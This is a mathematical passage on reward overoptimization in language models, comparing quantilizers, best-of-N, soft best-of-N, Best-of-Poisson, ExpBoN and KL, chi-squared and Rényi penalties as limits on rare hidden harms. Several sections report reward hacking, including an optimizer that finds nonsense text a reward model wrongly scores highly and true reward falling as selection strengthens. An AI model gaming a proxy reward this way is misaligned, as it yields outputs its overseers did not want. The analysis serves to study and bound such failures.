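With d = 1, σ_c = 1 and σ_w = 1.5, a model that starts at 50% accuracy peaks at 60% at β = 0.8, returns to 50% at β = 1.6, and falls to 0.25% at β = 4. Wrong answers might well have the wider spread of rewards, since some are obviously wrong and others are wrong in ways that the reward model happens to score highly.

### Hard thresholds under heavy-tailed error

A quantilizer keeps its 1/q bound under a heavy-tailed reward, but Kwa and colleagues show in their fifth theorem that its benefit can disappear. They condition on the reward exceeding a threshold t, as a quantilizer does when no outputs tie. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected outputs approaches the base average as t rises.

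Heavy tails have this effect because a very large sum of independent terms almost always comes from one very large term. Suppose the true value V is standard normal and the error X has the cubic tail from before, so P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x above 1. A threshold of 4 selects the top 2.8% of outputs, and their average true value is about 1.1. A threshold of 10 selects about one output in a thousand, with an average of 0.31, and a threshold of 100 selects one in a million, with an average of 0.03. At that last threshold, the reward of a selected output is almost entirely error, so knowing that it exceeds 100 gives almost no information about V.

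The cost bound holds at all three thresholds, with factors of about 36, 940 and a million. A developer who keeps making q smaller therefore loses both the benefit and most of the protection, and does best to stop early. The tilted distribution does not exist at any β, so the developer has no corresponding choice of β.

Kwa and colleagues simulated a similar process by drawing up to 65,536 pairs of V and X and keeping the pair with the highest sum. V had twice the standard deviation of X, except in the one case where X, the error, had infinite variance. With normal errors, true value rose steadily with the number of draws. With heavy-tailed errors, it usually rose at first and began to decline somewhere between 100 and 1,000 draws, though in one case it peaked near 100,000. With the infinite-variance error, selection never noticeably raised true value. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application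 to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) independently reached the same general conclusion, that the tail of the gap between goal and measure determines whether strong optimization is useless or harmful.

### Measurements of reward tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's rewards on random text were close to normally distributed, and so were Starling's on the model-written text. Starling's rewards on random text had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but the plots did not show whether it was heavier than every exponential tail. The model-written sequences are better evidence because no one would use random tokens as a base distribution.

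Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for high-scoring sequences, using an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to increase the reward. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with a base average of 0.33. Its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340, or a probability of roughly 10⁻⁵⁸². A model that returned this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the base model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. Selecting the top outputs of the base model would gain far more for the same KL divergence. The search found no sign of catastrophic Goodhart, but it covered a tiny part of a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

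Later results mostly agree for ordinary prompts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small Llama model completed each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem 5,000 times. The newer reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the results. The distributions as a whole were irregular, but a normal curve fitted the top 20% of scores almost perfectly. Nine further examples looked similar. This supports the normal example above as a model of real rewards, at least for events with probabilities down to about one in a few thousand. The calculation for a one-in-a-million harm extrapolates well past that point.

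Such extrapolation is risky in both directions. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for four language models. The index is positive for tails that shrink like a power of the score, zero for normal and exponential tails, and negative when there is a hard upper limit. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot have a heavy tail, but the standard method gave values from 0.9 to 1.2. After Zhou converted the scores to an unbounded scale, the estimates fell to between −0.18 and 0. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not run these stability checks on their reward models.

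A tail index of zero also doesn't settle whether Z is finite. Lognormal rewards and the cube of a normal reward both have an index of zero, and both make Z infinite at every positive β.

Optimization may also change the tails. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to find token sequences that a Skywork reward model wrongly scores highly, including nonsense text. Under a KL penalty, the sampled rewards developed a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, and scores from a second reward model eventually fell as the target reward kept rising. This shows that samples of ordinary text can miss high-reward regions that an optimizer will reach. It does not prove that the reward is heavy-tailed in the strict sense, since every finite sample gives a finite estimate of Z. Tails can also vary between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found widely different estimates across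 500 prompts, although they use "heavy" for rewards that cluster near a known maximum.

### The objection that outputs are finite in number

A language model has finitely many possible responses, so the reward has a maximum, Z is a finite sum, the tilt exists at every β, and M is finite. The reward therefore cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. They treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

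The objection is correct, but a finite M can be far too large to be useful. Suppose a developer has checked a million base outputs and found no harm. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence that the base probability of harm is at most about three in a million. To guarantee a rate of harm below 1% after selection, M must be below about 3,300. If M is above about 330,000, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

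For normal rewards with βσ = 2, M stays below 3,300 if the highest reward is at most 5 standard deviations above the mean, and below 330,000 if it is at most 7.3 above. Finiteness does not guarantee a maximum that low. If rewards stayed normal out to outputs as rare as the one Kwa and colleagues found, the maximum would be about 52 standard deviations above the mean and M would be about 10⁴⁴.

When a heavy tail is truncated, the effect of tilting depends almost entirely on where the truncation happens. For the cubic tail at β = 0.01, if no output scores above 1,000, the tilted distribution is nearly the same as the base distribution, with an average reward still close to 1.5, and M is about 22,000. If the highest reward is 10,000, the tilted distribution puts nearly all of its probability on outputs within a few hundred points of that maximum, and M is about 3 × 10¹³. The two base distributions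 differ only in outputs with a total probability of one in a billion, so no realistic test could tell them apart.

The error in the experiment with the word "the" also had a maximum, because it depended on the count of that word and responses had at most 256 tokens. A finite maximum gives useful protection only when it is low enough for the chosen β. A developer can cap the reward to make the maximum low enough, or can avoid relying on the maximum by selecting from a limited number of samples.

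## Choosing one of N samples

The simplest way to use a reward without further training is to draw several complete responses from the base model and return one of them. Best-of-N returns the highest-scoring of N draws. Soft best-of-N picks one of the N at random, with probability proportional to exp(βr). Both rules work even when the reward has no maximum and the tilted distribution does not exist. Under either rule, the expected hidden cost is at most N times that of the base model.

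### Why the factor cannot exceed N

A rule that returns one of its N draws can return a harmful output only if at least one draw is harmful. If the draws are independent and each is harmful with probability h, the probability that at least one is harmful is 1 − (1 − h)^N, which is at most Nh. The same bound applies to any single output y, so s(y) ≤ N · p(y), and the density ratio s(y)/p(y) never exceeds N.

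The bound on expected cost also has a direct proof. The returned output is one of the draws Y₁, …, Y_N, and costs are never negative, so its cost is at most the total cost of all the draws:

E_s[c] ≤ E[c(Y₁) + … + c(Y_N)] = N · E_p[c]

In the running example, choosing among 100 responses produces the harmful output at most one time in 10,000, the same limit as for the 0.01-quantilizer. The proof doesn't depend on the reward, so the limit holds even if the reward is heavy-tailed, full of errors, or a measure of harm. An attacker who draws 100 responses to a prompt and keeps the most harmful one gets the harmful output at most 100 times as often as someone who draws once. The proof covers complete, independent draws from the base distribution, so methods that select and resample partial responses require a separate argument.

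A rule can also determine after each draw whether to continue. By Wald's identity, its worst-case factor is then at most the average number of draws. The rejection sampler for the tilt accepts one draw in M on average, so it uses an average of M draws, and its worst-case factor is exactly M. If M is infinite, no such rule can sample exactly from the tilt with a finite average number of draws.

The factors can multiply, as with successive quantilizers. If a developer trains a model to imitate best-of-10 perfectly and then applies best-of-10 to the new model, density ratios relative to the original base distribution can reach 100.

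### Best-of-N and the best k of N

Best-of-N gets close to its ceiling when the highest-scoring outputs are rare. Let a be their total base probability, and suppose the rule breaks ties between draws at random. It returns a top output whenever it draws one, so its worst-case factor is

M = (1 − (1 − a)^N) / a

For N = 100, this is 2 when half of the base outputs tie for the highest reward, 63 when 1% do, 95 when 0.1% do, and almost exactly 100 when one in a million does. Best-of-N therefore has almost the same guarantee as a quantilizer with q = 1/N when top outputs are rare.

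At an equal factor, the quantilizer has the higher expected reward. A developer can get closer to the quantilizer by drawing N responses and picking one of the k highest-scoring uniformly at random. The expected cost is then the average cost of those k responses, which is at most 1/k of the total cost of all N, so the factor is at most N/k. As N and k grow in proportion, the lowest score among those k approaches the quantilizer's threshold, and the rule approaches the quantilizer with q = k/N.

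The table compares four rules, each with a factor of 10, for rewards that are ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the earlier comparison of the tilt and the quantilizer.

| Rule | Mean reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt, β = 10 | 0.900 | 1.30 |
| Best of 10 | 0.909 | 1.40 |
| Random choice from the best 5 of 50 | 0.941 | 1.90 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 0.950 | 2.30 |

Best-of-10 has a mean reward of 10/11, slightly above the tilt's. Choosing from the best 5 of 50 raises the mean most of the rest of the way to the quantilizer's, but takes five times as many draws. Both methods have the same limit on hidden cost, so whether the additional draws are worthwhile depends on how much the extra reward matters.

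### Why KL divergence ranks the rules differently

For evenly spread ranks, best-of-N gives an output of rank u a density ratio of N·u^(N−1). The log of this ratio is log N + (N − 1) log u. Among the outputs that best-of-N returns, log u averages −1/N, so the KL divergence is

log N − (N − 1)/N = log N − 1 + 1/N

This formula is exact when outputs never tie and is an upper bound in general. Aminian and colleagues credit the bound to Beirami and colleagues and to Mroueh. Earlier papers had treated the formula as exact, but it can be far too high when ties are common. For example, if half of all base outputs pass a test, best-of-1,000 almost always returns a pass and has a KL divergence of 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9.

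Which of two rules stays closer to the base distribution can depend on whether closeness is measured by KL divergence or by the worst-case factor. Best-of-20 and the 0.1-quantilizer have almost the same mean rank, 0.952 and 0.950. Best-of-20 has the lower KL divergence, 2.05 against 2.30, but its worst-case factor is 20, twice the quantilizer's.

As in the earlier comparison with the tilt, the logarithm gives large ratios little weight. About half of best-of-20's outputs have a ratio between 10 and 20, but log 20 is only 0.69 more than log 10. The other half have ratios below 10, which brings the average log ratio below log 10.

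A developer who compares selection rules by reward and KL divergence alone will therefore tend to prefer rules with a sharper peak. This is reasonable if the concern is a general drift in style or quality, but it can lead to the wrong choice if the concern is a rare and serious harm.

### Soft best-of-N and its two ceilings

Soft best-of-N treats all its draws alike, so the probability that it returns y is N times the probability that the first draw is y and the rule selects it. Dividing by p(y) gives the density ratio:

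w(y) = N · E[ 1 / (1 + Σ exp(β(r(Y_i) − r(y)))) ]

The sum runs over the other N − 1 draws. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues derived an equivalent formula in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). At β = 0, every term of the sum is 1 and the ratio is 1. As β grows, the terms for lower-scoring draws vanish and the rule becomes best-of-N.

Every term of the sum is positive, so w(y) is at most N. If the rewards have range R, every term is also at least exp(−βR), and therefore

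w(y) ≤ N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−βR))

Aminian and colleagues use this step to bound the KL divergence by the log of the right-hand side. The right-hand side never exceeds N or exp(βR), so the worst-case factor is at most the smaller of the two. At βR = 5, the right-hand side is 9.4 for N = 10, 60 for N = 100 and 129 for N = 1,000, and it approaches exp(5), or about 148, as N grows. The exact tilt's factors are the same for a pass/fail reward with a pass rate of 1/N.

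Soft best-of-N also never has a larger factor than the exact tilt. To see this, let y be an output with the highest reward, where the ratio is largest. Each term of the sum then lies between 0 and 1 and averages 1/M, where M is the tilt's factor. Because 1/(1 + x) is convex, the expectation is largest when each term is either 0 or 1. Working out that case gives

w(y) ≤ M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)^N)

In the earlier example with three outputs and β = 2, the factor is 3.11 for soft best-of-10, 3.94 for the exact tilt, and 8.03 for best-of-10.

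When the reward has no maximum, N is the only remaining limit on how much more likely soft best-of-N can make an output. For normally distributed rewards with βσ = 2, the exact tilt makes an output five standard deviations above the mean about 3,000 times as likely, and the ratio keeps rising for higher rewards. With soft best-of-100, the ratio for the same output is between 97 and 100, and no output's ratio can exceed 100. Lowering β does not reduce this limit. For any positive β, an output with a high enough reward is almost certain to be chosen over the other 99 draws, so the worst-case factor is still 100, although only more extreme outputs get close to it.

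Soft best-of-N also works for heavy-tailed rewards, where no tilt exists because the normalizer is infinite. For the earlier cubic tail, P(r > t) = 1/t³, with β = 0.01, the highest reward among a thousand draws is typically about 11. The weights exp(0.01r) are then nearly equal, so the output distribution stays close to the base distribution. Among a hundred billion draws, the highest reward is typically about 5,000, and that draw usually receives almost all the probability, so the rule is practically best-of-N. The infinite normalizer therefore has no practical effect at a realistic number of samples.

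### How quickly the samplers approach the tilt

A developer who wants the exact tilt needs a large N, which raises the upper bound on hidden cost. If the tilt has a finite M, the sampler's factor never exceeds M. Otherwise, every extra draw weakens the guarantee, without limit.

Verdun and colleagues calculate how many draws the approximation needs. Let V be the variance of the tilt's density ratio under the base distribution. They prove that

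KL(tilt ‖ soft best-of-N) ≤ log(1 + V/N)

V is at most M − 1, so N must be well above M for the bound to guarantee a close match for every reward distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, replacing V with a quantity that depends only on β gives a bound of sinh²(β/2)/N. With N = 100, this is 0.37 at β = 5 but 55 at β = 10, which is useless. The bound guarantees a KL divergence of at most 0.1 for β up to 3.7 with 100 draws and up to 8.3 with 10,000, so the permitted β grows only with the logarithm of N.

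The 1/N rate they call sharp seems too pessimistic for a fixed, finite set of outputs. Expanding the closed form shows that, for such a set, each density ratio differs from the tilt's by an amount of order 1/N, so the KL divergence shrinks as 1/N². In the three-output example with N = 10, their bound is 0.045 and the actual divergence is 0.006.

Verdun and colleagues assume finitely many outputs, so a highest reward always exists, but their proof of the general bound requires only that V be finite. For normally distributed rewards, V is finite at every β. At βσ = 2, V is about 54, and with 1,000 draws the KL divergence from the tilt is at most 0.052. The sampler's worst-case factor is 1,000 and the tilt's is infinite, so a small KL divergence does not imply similar guarantees against rare harms. For exponentially distributed rewards with mean μ, V is finite only when β is below 1/(2μ), half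 the value at which the tilt stops existing.

They also bound the loss in expected reward, but only for rewards between 0 and 1. When the highest reward is 1, soft best-of-N falls short of the tilt's expected reward by at most a fraction (M − 1)/(M − 1 + N). For a pass/fail reward with β = 5 and a pass rate of 1%, M is 60, so the shortfall is at most 37% with 100 draws and 5.6% with 1,000.

ExpBoN, the faster method from Liu and colleagues, adds random noise to each score and returns the draw with the highest total. It picks the draw with the largest βr(Y_i) + E_i, where each E_i is an independent exponential random number with mean 1. (Soft best-of-N is equivalent to the same procedure with a different noise distribution, the Gumbel.) Liu and colleagues prove that its output distribution is an exact mixture:

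(1 − (1 − 1/M)^N) · tilt + (1 − 1/M)^N · remainder

The weights match those of a rejection sampler that stops after N draws. Each draw passes the acceptance test with probability 1/M, and if at least one passes, the output follows the tilt exactly. With M = 100, the tilt's share, which is the probability that at least one draw passes, is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 459. In the three-output example with N = 10, the KL divergence from the tilt is 0.0004, about one seventeenth of the divergence for soft best-of-N.

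ExpBoN's worst-case factor is exactly M · (1 − (1 − 1/M)^N), which is the upper limit on soft best-of-N's factor at the same N and β. In the three-output example, ExpBoN's factor is 3.73 and soft best-of-N's is 3.11. Liu and colleagues prove that ExpBoN's expected reward is never lower than soft best-of-N's, but they warn that approaching the tilted distribution faster can make reward hacking worse when the proxy is poor.

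ExpBoN uses a rejection sampler that can stop at the first accepted draw, which saves computation. In a two-model drafting system, replacing soft best-of-N with ExpBoN cut estimated computation by 14% to 39% for Qwen2.5-Math models, with comparable accuracy. For Qwen3 models with 16 candidates, the saving was up to 45%.

The mixture formula depends on there being a highest reward much more than Verdun and colleagues' general bound does. If there is no highest reward, M is infinite and the tilt's guaranteed share is zero for every N. If M is finite but enormous, the guaranteed share is still negligible in practice. In the earlier example of normal rewards that extend to extremely rare outputs, M is 10⁴⁴, so the guaranteed share with a million draws is only about 10⁻³⁸. ExpBoN still runs in both cases, and its factor is still at most N.

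### Reward hacking as N and β grow

The limit of N applies to the worst possible cost function. Experiments on reward hacking instead measure average true reward, which can fall long before the hidden-cost bound becomes useless.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-N with a small language model, Olmo-2 1B, on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They drew up to 256 responses per prompt, converted the reward model's scores to ranks, and had GPT-4o grade the selected responses for harmlessness. With a weak reward model, Beaver 7B, harmlessness declined at large N under best-of-N and declined less under soft best-of-N. The differences were small. The plot's vertical axis runs only from 0.48 to 0.52, while the axis for the stronger reward model, ArmoRM 8B, runs from 0.50 to 0.85.

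The experiments with Beaver used values of β from 2 to 128. With exact ranks, β = 8 keeps the worst-case factor at about 8 or below for every N, while best-of-256 can reach 256. Smoothing also helped with a third reward model, Tulu 13B, in experiments with β between 0.1 and 1. The useful value of β therefore seems to vary greatly between reward models, even after rewards are converted to ranks.

Their theory also predicts that an intermediate β is best, but the bounds behind this prediction are loose. In one simulated example, true rewards are 0 or 1, 5% of base outputs are optimal, and the proxy is wrong 5% of the time. With 256 draws, their upper bound on the loss of true reward is lowest at β = 1.9, at about 5.2, compared with 9.3 for best-of-256. Both bounds are uninformative because the actual loss cannot exceed 1.

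Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, made the number of draws random. Their method, Best-of-Poisson, adds 1 to a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, draws that many responses and returns the best. Since μ can take any positive value, the developer can adjust the strength of selection continuously, without a second parameter. For evenly spread ranks, the density ratio at rank u is

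(μu + 1) · exp(μ(u − 1))

Its maximum is μ + 1, the average number of draws. At μ = 9, the factor is 10, the mean rank is 0.901 and the KL divergence is 1.32, all very close to the values for the tilt with β = 10. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that the KL divergence never exceeds that of the tilt with the same mean reward by more than 0.007.

Best-of-Poisson has been proposed as a practical stand-in for the result of RLHF, but it works as one only when the reward is a rank, because it uses only the order of the scores. In the earlier example of rare outputs with a reward of 20, it multiplies their probability by at most μ + 1, whereas the tilt gives them nearly all the probability.

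In a controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt with Pythia 1.4B and scored them with a reward model of the same size. They set the true reward equal to this score except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. When this exception covered only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from about 50 draws onward.

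A simplified version shows why the choice of rule matters. Suppose true value equals the proxy rank up to 0.95, then falls linearly to zero at rank 1. The base distribution's average true value is 0.475. Best-of-N raises the average to a peak of 0.72 at N = 6, but it falls to 0.34 by N = 50. The exact tilt peaks at 0.70 with β = 7. The best quantilizer, with q = 0.22, reaches 0.78, and its worst-case factor is only 4.5. It includes many good outputs just below rank 0.95, while the other two rules put more probability near rank 1.

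Khalaf and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 12,600 responses per prompt from a fine-tuned Pythia 1.4B. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward. The proxies were much smaller Pythia models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM. In some runs, 25% of the labels were wrong. Where true reward rose and then fell, stopping at the right N recovered the peak for best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson, and tuning β did the same for soft best-of-N. For proxies that were misleading from the start, the best setting was β = 0, which returns an ordinary base output. In a conference presentation, Khalaf and colleagues report similar benefits on the MMLU Pro and GPQA benchmarks with reward models of 8 billion parameters.

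The tuning algorithm HedgeTune needs a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores. It searches for the setting at which stronger selection stops raising the average true reward. For the exact tilt, this is the β at which proxy and true reward become uncorrelated among the tilted outputs.

The search relies on a theorem that average true reward has at most one peak or trough as selection becomes stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state it for every bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too general. Suppose outputs are ranked by the proxy, and true reward is 1 for those in the top 0.01% and those between the top 10% and the top 1%, and 0 for the rest. Best-of-N then averages a true reward of 0.09 at N = 1, 0.70 at N = 20, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and nearly 1 at N = 100,000. The theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as proxy rank rises, as in the controlled experiment.

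Tuning N on average true reward can miss a harm as rare as one in a million, just as calibrating the strength of the tilt can. With best-of-N, however, the chosen N still limits how much more common that harm can become.

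## Limiting KL, chi-squared or Rényi divergence instead

Few training methods limit the largest density ratio directly. Most penalize the KL divergence, and some newer ones penalize the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared density ratio under the base distribution, minus one. Both are averages, so a rare output can have a very large ratio without raising them much. Limiting either divergence still bounds the hidden cost, but the developer must know more about the cost than its mean.

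### Three summaries of the same ratios

The worst-case factor, the chi-squared divergence and the KL divergence all summarize the density ratios of outputs drawn from the selected distribution s. M is the largest ratio. The mean squared ratio under the base distribution equals the ordinary mean under s, because E_p[w²] = E_s[w]. The KL divergence is the average of log w under s, so exp(KL) is the geometric mean. A geometric mean never exceeds an ordinary mean, and neither exceeds the maximum:

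exp(KL) ≤ E_p[w²] ≤ M

Every output that a 0.1-quantilizer without ties can return has a ratio of 10, so all three quantities are 10. In general, if M is at most 10, the mean squared ratio is at most 10 and the KL divergence is at most log 10, but limiting either average does not cap M.

KL divergence is popular partly because developers can measure it. They sample from the trained model and average the log ratios, which rarely vary enough to make the estimate unreliable. The mean squared ratio is harder to estimate because one rare output with a ratio of a million can dominate it. Samples alone can never rule out a larger M, since an output that wasn't sampled could have a higher ratio.

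### What the developer must know about the cost

A cap on the density ratio requires only the mean cost, because E_s[c] ≤ M · E_p[c] for every non-negative cost.

For a limit on the mean squared ratio, apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the change of measure:

E_s[c] = E_p[w · c] ≤ √(E_p[w²] · E_p[c²])

The developer now needs the mean square of the cost. In return, the cost no longer needs a floor. Large harms and large benefits both add to the mean square, so they cannot cancel as they can in the mean. Applying the same inequality to w − 1 and c − E_p[c] gives a slightly tighter version, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence:

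E_s[c] ≤ E_p[c] + √(χ² · Var_p(c))

For a limit on KL divergence, choose any positive number θ and let t be the base distribution tilted by the hidden cost itself, so that t(y) is proportional to p(y) · exp(θc(y)). Substituting this formula into KL(s‖t) gives

KL(s‖t) = KL(s‖p) − θ · E_s[c] + log E_p[exp(θc)]

The left side is never negative, so

E_s[c] ≤ (KL(s‖p) + log E_p[exp(θc)]) / θ

This is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. It holds for every positive θ, so the developer can use whichever gives the lowest bound. The bound depends on the average of exp(θc) under the base distribution, called an exponential moment. If the cost is heavy-tailed, this average is infinite for every positive θ and the inequality gives no guarantee, just as a KL penalty fails to control a heavy-tailed reward.

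These requirements differ most when harms vary in severity. For example, a harm of cost 1 with a probability of one in a million and a harm of cost 1,000 with a probability of one in a billion both have a mean cost of 0.000001, so with M = 10 the expected cost after selection is at most 0.00001 for either. With a mean squared ratio of 10, the limits are about 0.003 for the first harm and 0.1 for the second. With a KL divergence of log 10, they are about 0.2 and 130.

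If the maximum cost is known, we don't need separate evidence about the higher moments. When no output costs more than c_max, c² is at most c_max · c, so the mean square is at most c_max times the mean. For the KL bound, the worst case with that mean and maximum is a cost that is always zero or c_max.

### A one-in-a-million harm under each limit

When the cost is 1 if a harm happens and 0 otherwise, the harm's base probability determines every moment of the cost. The table gives the highest probability the harm can have under each limit.

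| Base probability | Largest ratio of 10 | Mean squared ratio of 10 | KL divergence of log 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 32% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | 0.3% | 20% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000001% | 0.009% | 13% |

Under the KL limit, making the harm a thousand times rarer in the base distribution reduces its worst-case probability only from 20% to 13%, because the harm's share of the KL divergence grows with the logarithm of its density ratio. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million harm stays below 1%, a developer could allow a density ratio of up to 10,000 or a mean squared ratio of about 100, but a KL divergence of only 0.08.

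The 20% limit holds for every distribution within that KL divergence, but a particular tilt may have a much lower limit. Among tilts with a KL divergence of log 10, the limit depends on how the reward is distributed, so readers can't work it out if a developer reports only the KL divergence. If the reward is an evenly spread rank, β is 27.2 and the harm's probability is at most 0.003%. If the reward is normally distributed, the limit is 0.46%. If the reward is 1 for the harmful output and 0 for everything else, β is about 12.4 and the harm's probability reaches 20%.

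The chi-squared bound is useful for a tilt whose reward has no maximum. The mean squared ratio of a tilt is

E_p[exp(2βr)] / (E_p[exp(βr)])²

If rewards under the base distribution are normal with standard deviation σ, the mean squared density ratio between the tilted and base distributions is exp(β²σ²), averaged over the base distribution. At βσ = 2 it is about 55, although the maximum ratio M is infinite. The expected cost after tilting is then at most 7.4 times the root mean square cost under the base distribution. A harm with a base probability of one in a million therefore has a probability of at most 0.74% after tilting. The exact worst case is 0.3%.

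### Rényi divergence, from the tilt to the quantilizer

All three limits belong to one family. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α(s‖p) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_s[w^(α−1)]

The Rényi divergence of order 1 is the KL divergence (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*). At order 2 it is the log of the mean squared ratio, and at infinite order it is log M. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios.

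Writing under the username jessicata (2016), in *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor proposed this family as a set of compromises between imitating the base distribution and maximizing a score. The agent chooses s to maximize

E_s[r] − (1/β) · D_α(s‖p)

At order 1, the solution is the exponential tilt. At infinite order, it is a quantilizer, because the quantilizer has the highest expected reward for any given M, and the penalty weight determines q. If ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best q is 2/β. With β = 20, the tilt and the quantilizer both have a mean rank of 0.95, but the worst-case factor is 20 for the tilt and 10 for the quantilizer.

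For orders between these ends, setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that the density ratio is proportional to

(r − m)^(1/(α−1)) for rewards above some threshold m, and zero below it

At order 2 the ratio rises linearly above the threshold, and at order 3 it rises like a square root. The curve approaches the quantilizer's single step as the order grows and the exponent shrinks toward zero, and it approaches an exponential as the order falls toward 1.

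The guarantee against hidden cost also changes gradually with the order of the divergence. By Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz, a limit on the divergence of order α bounds the expected cost using the cost's moment of order α/(α − 1). This moment is the mean square when α is 2 and approaches the mean as α grows. If the Rényi divergence is at most log 10, the probability of a one-in-a-million harm can rise to about 2% at order 1.5, 0.3% at order 2, 0.05% at order 3 and 0.003% at order 10.

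Taylor remarked that a distribution trained at infinite Rényi order avoids giving any action a much higher probability than the base distribution does, whereas one trained at any finite order may not. The post illustrates this with Sudoku. Suppose that people and an AI can both solve a puzzle, but the AI cannot solve it the way a person would, so its imitation of a person succeeds only one time in a million. Capping the probability ratio at 10 keeps the success rate at or below 0.001%, while a KL limit of log 10 permits up to 20%. The higher success rate comes from solutions that are no longer much like a person's. A KL limit can also allow rare harmful actions to become much more likely in the same way.

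Training at infinite order is also approximate. Taylor suggested estimating log M as the log of the largest ratio in a sample from the distribution being trained. An output with a base probability of one in a billion and a new probability of one in 100,000 has a ratio of 10,000, but a sample of a thousand outputs would contain it only about 1% of the time.

Orders below 1 give even less protection. In a comment on the post, the user orthonormal pointed out that order 0 amounts to plain maximization, because the penalty is zero as long as every base output keeps a nonzero probability.

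### Reward errors measured in mean square

Huang and colleagues apply the order-2 bound to reward errors. They assume that the proxy reward r and the true reward v both lie between 0 and R, and measure the proxy's quality by its mean squared error on base outputs, ε² = E_p[(r − v)²]. If the cost is the absolute error |r − v|, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound implies that its average after selection is at most √(E_p[w²] · ε²). For example, if ε = 0.01 and E_p[w²] = 100, the average error is at most 0.1.

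A selection rule's regret is its shortfall in expected true reward relative to a comparator, which is some other distribution over outputs that has a high true reward. Let C be the comparator's coverage, defined as its mean squared density ratio to the base distribution. When C is large, the base distribution rarely produces the outputs that the comparator favors.

No rule can guarantee a small regret when C is large. For any C of at least 16 that the base distribution allows, they construct a problem in which a given rule's regret is at least

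¼ · √(C · ε²)

A proxy can be accurate on typical outputs but badly wrong about the rare outputs that the comparator favors. More samples don't remove this obstacle, because the rule has no access to the true reward.

For best-of-N, they prove an upper bound on regret that, apart from constants, is the sum of two terms:

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

The first term shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an output as good as the comparator's. The second term is the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the error for best-of-N, since its ratio never exceeds N. With ε = 0.01, the second term rises from 0.1 at N = 100 to 1 at N = 10,000. They also construct problems in which regret grows like √(N · ε²), apart from logarithmic factors.

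Even with the best N, best-of-N has regret of at least order ε^(2/3) in these constructions, while the lower bound for all rules is of order ε. At ε = 0.001, these rates are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. If the comparator's largest ratio is small, an N slightly above that ratio brings the regret close to order ε. Best-of-N therefore competes well with a quantilizer but less well with a comparator that makes a few outputs extremely likely.

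When the developer knows the mean cost, a squared-error guarantee can be much weaker than the bound of N. Suppose the proxy overrates one output in a million by 1 and is otherwise exact. Best-of-100 then has an expected overrating of at most 0.0001, but the Cauchy–Schwarz bound is 0.01. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is larger because it also covers less concentrated errors with the same mean square, such as an overrating of 0.01 on 1% of outputs. If those outputs score highest, best-of-100 returns one of them 63% of the time, so its expected overrating is about 0.006.

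### The chi-squared rule

To reach the best possible rate, Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one on half the chi-squared divergence. In the convention used here, with 1/β as the weight on the penalty, the optimal density ratio is

w(y) = max(0, β · (r(y) − m))

The threshold m makes the ratios average to 1 under the base distribution. The straight line is the order-2 case in the Rényi family.

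The rule has a much lower ceiling on M than the tilt does. The ratios are never below β(r − m), and they average to 1, so β(E_p[r] − m) is at most 1. Rearranging gives

M = β(r_max − m) ≤ 1 + β(r_max − E_p[r]) ≤ 1 + βR

The tilt's ceiling is exp(βR). At βR = 5, the chi-squared ceiling is 6 and the tilt's is 148. At βR = 10, they are 11 and about 22,000. The chi-squared rule therefore has a guarantee of the same form as the quantilizer's, against every non-negative hidden cost, and its ceiling grows only linearly with the reward range.

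In their comparison, Huang and colleagues state that the tilt's largest ratio is at least exp(βR). That ratio can't exceed exp(βR), so their statement is best read as giving the worst-case order of growth. The ratio approaches exp(βR) only when nearly all base outputs score near zero. For a pass/fail reward with βR = 5 and a pass rate of 10%, the largest ratio is 9.4 for the tilt and 5.5 for the chi-squared rule. At a pass rate of one in a million, the ratios are 148 and 6.

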